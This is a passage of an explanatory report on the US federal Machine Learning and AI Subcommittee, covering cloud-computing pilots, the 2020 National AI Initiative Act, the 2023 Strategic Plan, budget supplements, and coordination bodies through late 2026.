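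Internet2's *Research Computing in the Cloud*, the final report on the meetings, came out in October. Internet2 sent it to the participants and to the National AI Research Resource Task Force, a separate body that Congress had ordered to plan shared computing for AI research. Parker and Gianchandani also co-chaired the task force. Gianchandani presented early lessons from the cloud pilots at its first meeting in July 2021, a year before the subcommittee published its own findings, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021).

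Those findings appeared in July 2022 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This time the subcommittee was the named author. It gave several figures on the size of the agencies' programs:

- NIH's cloud program, STRIDES, supported more than 2,700 academic and medical institutions and over 300,000 people.
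- NIH had put 36.4 petabytes of genetic sequencing data on two commercial clouds. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)
- NOAA had made 10 petabytes of weather and environmental data available on three.
- The US Geological Survey's cloud program supported 29 uses of AI after about a year. Four were in regular operation, including one that identifies bat species from sound recordings.

These figures show that researchers had access to a lot of data and computing, but most of the figures are not specific to AI. STRIDES, for instance, serves biomedical research in general, and the subcommittee did not report how many STRIDES users worked on AI. It also did not report how much money was saved, one of the measures the Select Committee had wanted in the evaluation. The Geological Survey's figures are the most informative because they count AI projects and show how many went into use.

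The practical lessons were fairly modest. Programs worked better when they had a dedicated team, checked users' identities, offered training and prepared common computing steps in advance so that researchers did not have to repeat them. The Air Force Research Laboratory had used the cloud to run large AI experiments on advanced graphics processors, which are commonly used to train AI and were very hard to buy.

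The obstacles were mostly administrative. Researchers could use up their computing credits by accident if they chose the wrong settings. Cloud bills vary from month to month, which is hard to reconcile with federal purchasing rules, and officials were unsure which budget categories could pay for which services. Understaffed offices were slow to open accounts. Agencies had no authoritative government-wide guidance on which cloud services they could use, and few federal employees had formal training in the technology.

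The subcommittee suggested that agencies buy cloud services together to get better terms, share advice on avoiding overspending, and write a guide to choosing between the cloud and their own machines. The report is optimistic about the cloud, but the subcommittee did not simply adopt the view of the cloud companies that took part in the meetings, which had an interest in selling more services. Joint purchasing could lower those companies' prices, and an honest guide would sometimes lead researchers not to use the cloud.

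### Whether the task forces met

The three task forces were due by 15 February 2021, less than four weeks after President Biden took office. On 3 February, Alterovitz (2021), a Veterans Affairs official who had helped write the 2020 report, gave a presentation titled *Leveraging Cloud Computing for AI R&D*. Alterovitz repeated the instructions to form the task forces but did not say that any had started work.

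There is no public sign that the task forces ever did, and no report from any of them is known. The subcommittee's 2022 report summarizes the four recommendations without mentioning task forces. *NSTC Releases Report on Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing* (Hunter, 2022), a summary of that report for computer scientists, likewise describes the talks with cloud companies as the follow-up.

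The subcommittee probably replaced the task forces with a single project. All eight people who wrote the 2020 report also worked on the 2022 one, along with two new colleagues, and the later report covers training, signing in and moving software between clouds. That was a reasonable way to save effort, especially after a change of president, but it produced less than the Select Committee had asked for. The skills task force was supposed to establish the minimum skills researchers needed, and another was supposed to publish best practices for moving software. Twenty months later, the subcommittee still listed better training and portable software among the things agencies could work on.

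It is harder to tell whether the subcommittee delivered the yearly reports on the pilots. They were meant for the Select Committee, so the subcommittee could have delivered them without publishing them. The 2022 report covers much of the same material, but the subcommittee did not present it as one of a yearly series.

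## The 2020 AI law and the subcommittee's place since then

Before 2021, the MLAI Subcommittee and the Select Committee existed only at the White House's discretion. Congress put part of this system into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The act does not mention the MLAI Subcommittee, so the White House can still change or close it.

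### What Congress put into law

The act requires the president to run a National AI Initiative. Its aims are to keep the US ahead in AI research, promote trustworthy AI, prepare workers, and coordinate research among civilian, defense and intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, which contains the act's text, the initiative ends on 1 January 2031. The act provides for three bodies:

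- An interagency committee coordinates the agencies' AI research and training programs. The director of OSTP, acting through the NSTC, must "establish or designate" it.
- The National AI Initiative Office in OSTP gives the committee technical and administrative support. It is also the government's contact point on AI for agencies, companies and the public.
- The National AI Advisory Committee, made up of outside experts, advises the president and the office.

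Under the U.S. Code, the interagency committee had to write a strategic plan, with metrics for judging the agencies' work, by the start of 2023 and must update it at least every three years. Each year it must propose a coordinated AI budget to the Office of Management and Budget. It must also send a spending report to 15 congressional committees within 90 days of the president's budget request.

The law left the choice of committee to OSTP. In January 2021 the White House announced that the Select Committee would take the role and that it was "being expanded and made permanent." This overstated the committee's permanence, since OSTP can designate another body and the initiative itself has an end date. Under the act, the OSTP director now shares the chair with the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation or the Energy Department, in yearly rotation, and DARPA is no longer one of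 the chairs.

The MLAI Subcommittee stayed one level down but had close ties to the new office. Lynne Parker, already a co-chair of the subcommittee, became the office's founding director, according to ACM SIGAI, the AI group of a professional society for computer scientists.

Congress gave the outside advisory committee one subject that overlaps with the subcommittee's work, "progress toward artificial general intelligence." In 2016 the subcommittee took on the job of watching for AI milestones, and official descriptions from 2023 and 2024 still include that job. There is no public sign of an updated list of milestones from those years.

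### The 2023 Strategic Plan

OSTP asked for comments on a new Strategic Plan in February 2022, and the Select Committee issued the plan in May 2023, more than four months after the legal deadline. The plan kept the eight existing strategies and added a ninth, on working with other countries. One example of such cooperation was a jointly funded research program with Australia's national science agency.

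By 2023 the subcommittee had a smaller formal role in the Strategic Plan. In 2019 the NSTC made it responsible for creating and maintaining the plan, but in the 2023 plan the White House said its job was to "consult in the development" of research priorities. This fits the act, which makes the interagency committee responsible for the plan.

The list of 27 writers also suggests that most of the drafting took place outside the subcommittee. It includes all three co-chairs of the AI Interagency Working Group but only one of the subcommittee's four, Elham Tabassi of NIST. But at least five other writers, from Agriculture, Energy, NASA, State and Veterans Affairs, were representing their agencies on the subcommittee by late 2024. Some may already have been doing so in 2023, which would have given the subcommittee more influence than its formal role implies.

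The plan's metrics include spending on AI research and the number of scholarships, joint programs, and users of a planned national computing service for researchers. Most of these measure effort, and an agency could spend twice as much and open more test sites without producing better research.

### Budget reports and new leaders

The act's yearly spending report is published with NITRD's older budget report as a supplement to the president's budget. For fiscal year 2024, NITRD reported a request of $10.9 billion for computing research of all kinds, with AI spending up 19.2 percent. The MLAI Subcommittee and the NITRD Subcommittee jointly issued the next supplement, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). It shows an AI request of $3.3 billion, about three times what agencies spent in 2015, though agencies may have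 counted AI spending differently then. Roughly $2 billion was for projects mainly about AI, and the rest was for AI work within other projects.

The supplement came out on 27 November 2024, almost two months into the fiscal year it covered. By then it could tell Congress what agencies had asked for, but it was too late to shape the request. It also lists the subcommittee's leaders, who had changed since the previous year:

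| Agency | May 2023 | July and November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Travis Hoppe, Diane Staheli |
| National Science Foundation | Erwin Gianchandani | Tess deBlanc-Knowles |
| NIST | Elham Tabassi | Elham Tabassi |
| Energy Department | Stephen Binkley | Ceren Susut |

Hoppe and Staheli both represented the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created. The office was therefore helping to lead the subcommittee, which the law did not mention. The Department of Transportation had rejoined, and Daniel Oates, a co-chair in 2017, still represented the State Department. Four seats were vacant, including both Justice Department seats.

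### Biden's executive order on AI

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which assigned much of the work directly to agencies. Nine of them sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid. NIST worked on guidance for generative AI, and the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department started a pilot program meant to train 500 researchers by 2025.

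In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget issued a policy on how the government should use AI. The MLAI Subcommittee's tasks under its 2016 charter had included coordinating that use, but the subcommittee, unlike the budget office, cannot instruct agencies.

The subcommittee's known contribution was to help report on the results. In July 2024 it joined NITRD and the working group in issuing the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which has boxes highlighting research that supported Biden's order. None of the subcommittee's five co-chairs was among the 12 writers. A table in the report shows which of 21 agencies and offices were working on each of the nine strategies. A mark means only "some level of effort," so a small project counts as much as a large program.

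### The second Trump administration

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Michael Kratsios, who had announced the Select Committee in 2018, became OSTP director in March. OSTP led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the plan recommended that the NSTC set minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI. This is evidence that the council was still in use, but not that the MLAI Subcommittee was.

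The administration also began work on a new Strategic Plan. On 29 April 2025 it published a request for comments, with replies due a month later, and the AI Action Plan recommended that OSTP lead the update. The 2020 act requires an update at least every three years, so one was due by May 2026, but there is no sign that the new plan had appeared by December 2026.

The budget reports seem to have stopped as well. In July 2026 the page for NITRD's *Supplement to the President's Budget* (2024) still listed the November 2024 report first. Officials may have sent later figures to Congress without posting them. These gaps also involve the Select Committee and NITRD, so they do not establish what happened to the MLAI Subcommittee in particular.

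On 14 January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, with Kratsios as the only witness. The House Science Committee's background paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists preparing legislation to reauthorize the 2020 act as one purpose. It also includes a question about how OSTP was coordinating with agencies. Its summary of the act covers OSTP and the main research agencies but omits the interagency committee, which suggests that these NSTC bodies were not a priority for the House staff.

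In June the House Science Committee approved several AI bills, including one on AI education in schools, by 34 votes to 1. No reauthorization of the 2020 act appears to have become law by December, but the act had not expired and its duties still applied.

### The changed NITRD web page

In November 2025 NITRD still described the AI Interagency Working Group as supporting "activities tasked by" the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee. This is weak evidence that either body was active. NITRD's page listed the same three co-chairs as in July 2024 and still gave Biden's 2023 plan as the basis of the group's work, so staff may not have updated it.

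By October 2026 NITRD had rewritten the page. The group was now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. It had four co-chairs, from the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Science Foundation and NIST, and still had 32 participating agencies. The page no longer included the nine strategies or mentioned the Select Committee or the MLAI Subcommittee, even in the sentence on why the group was formed in 2018.

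The new name stems from an executive order of 29 September. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the order told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to acknowledge the older term.

The order might also explain the missing names. Both NSTC bodies have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, and staff may have found it easier to delete the names than to guess at new ones. The page keeps the old term in the titles of past requests for comments, but those are fixed historical titles. The two bodies may instead have stopped giving the group work, or have closed. The page alone does not show which explanation is right.

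Other evidence does not settle whether the MLAI Subcommittee is still active either. There is no public notice that the White House ended it or renewed its charter, and no public record of a meeting since Trump returned to office. The lack of a renewal notice is weak evidence that it ended, because it kept publishing for almost three years after its charter's last known end date, 31 December 2021. Its last known publication is the budget supplement of November 2024. After two years with no known public activity, it was probably inactive or working under another name, but officials may still have been meeting in private.

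### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

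The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Force would work for 120 days and then make recommendations to the president. Kupor said AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies. The group also has to reconcile officials who want some government review of new models with others who worry that regulation would slow companies down.

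The MLAI Subcommittee mainly coordinated long-term research, while the Force is a short-term political group that deals with regulation and with people outside the government. Michael is the only one of the Force's four leaders whose main job is research. The Force shares one weakness with the subcommittee, since Stan noted that it had no budget or legal authority of its own. Its members' rank and access to the president may partly make up for that.

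There is no evidence that the Force replaced the subcommittee. Someone would still need to coordinate research programs, and NITRD's renamed working group has that job.

### Whether NSTC bodies need more authority

One side of this debate wants coordination to have a firmer legal basis. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026), a letter for the January hearing, pointed out that several AI efforts depended heavily on coordination within the executive branch. These included testing AI systems and letting companies try out products under relaxed rules. The foundation favored using a reauthorized 2020 act to give such efforts a durable basis in law. A law usually stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but an NSTC subcommittee can disappear without an announcement.

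Others have been more concerned about resources. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) asked the administration to "fully resource" the National AI Initiative Office. The act requires the office to have enough staff, including people on loan from agencies, but leaves OSTP to estimate the cost each year. At the January hearing, House Democrats asked whether agencies that had lost many employees could carry out the AI Action Plan, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Several also worried that Trump's 2026 budget request was too small. A committee could make little use of new powers if its members had no staff to do the work.

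One reason to keep NSTC bodies as forums for agreement is the design of the 2020 act, under which agencies join the interagency committee only if their heads and the OSTP director agree. The act also leaves the powers of the intelligence agencies unchanged. Agencies answer to Congress for their money and legal duties, so if a subcommittee could overrule them, it would be harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision. Defense and intelligence officials might also share less with a body that could give them orders. The drawback is that work can be slow and any agency can decline to take part.

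Experience since 2021 suggests that legal duties help but are not enough. The 2023 plan was late, the next one seems to be overdue, and the act's section on the interagency committee sets no penalty for either. But the deadlines are public, so Congress can at least see when officials miss them. That is harder with the MLAI Subcommittee because no charter for it after 2021 is publicly known. Current, published charters, a named official for each task and a small permanent staff would address these problems more directly than power over other agencies would. NIST's own standards plan was on time while the shared cloud report was late, which also supports this view.
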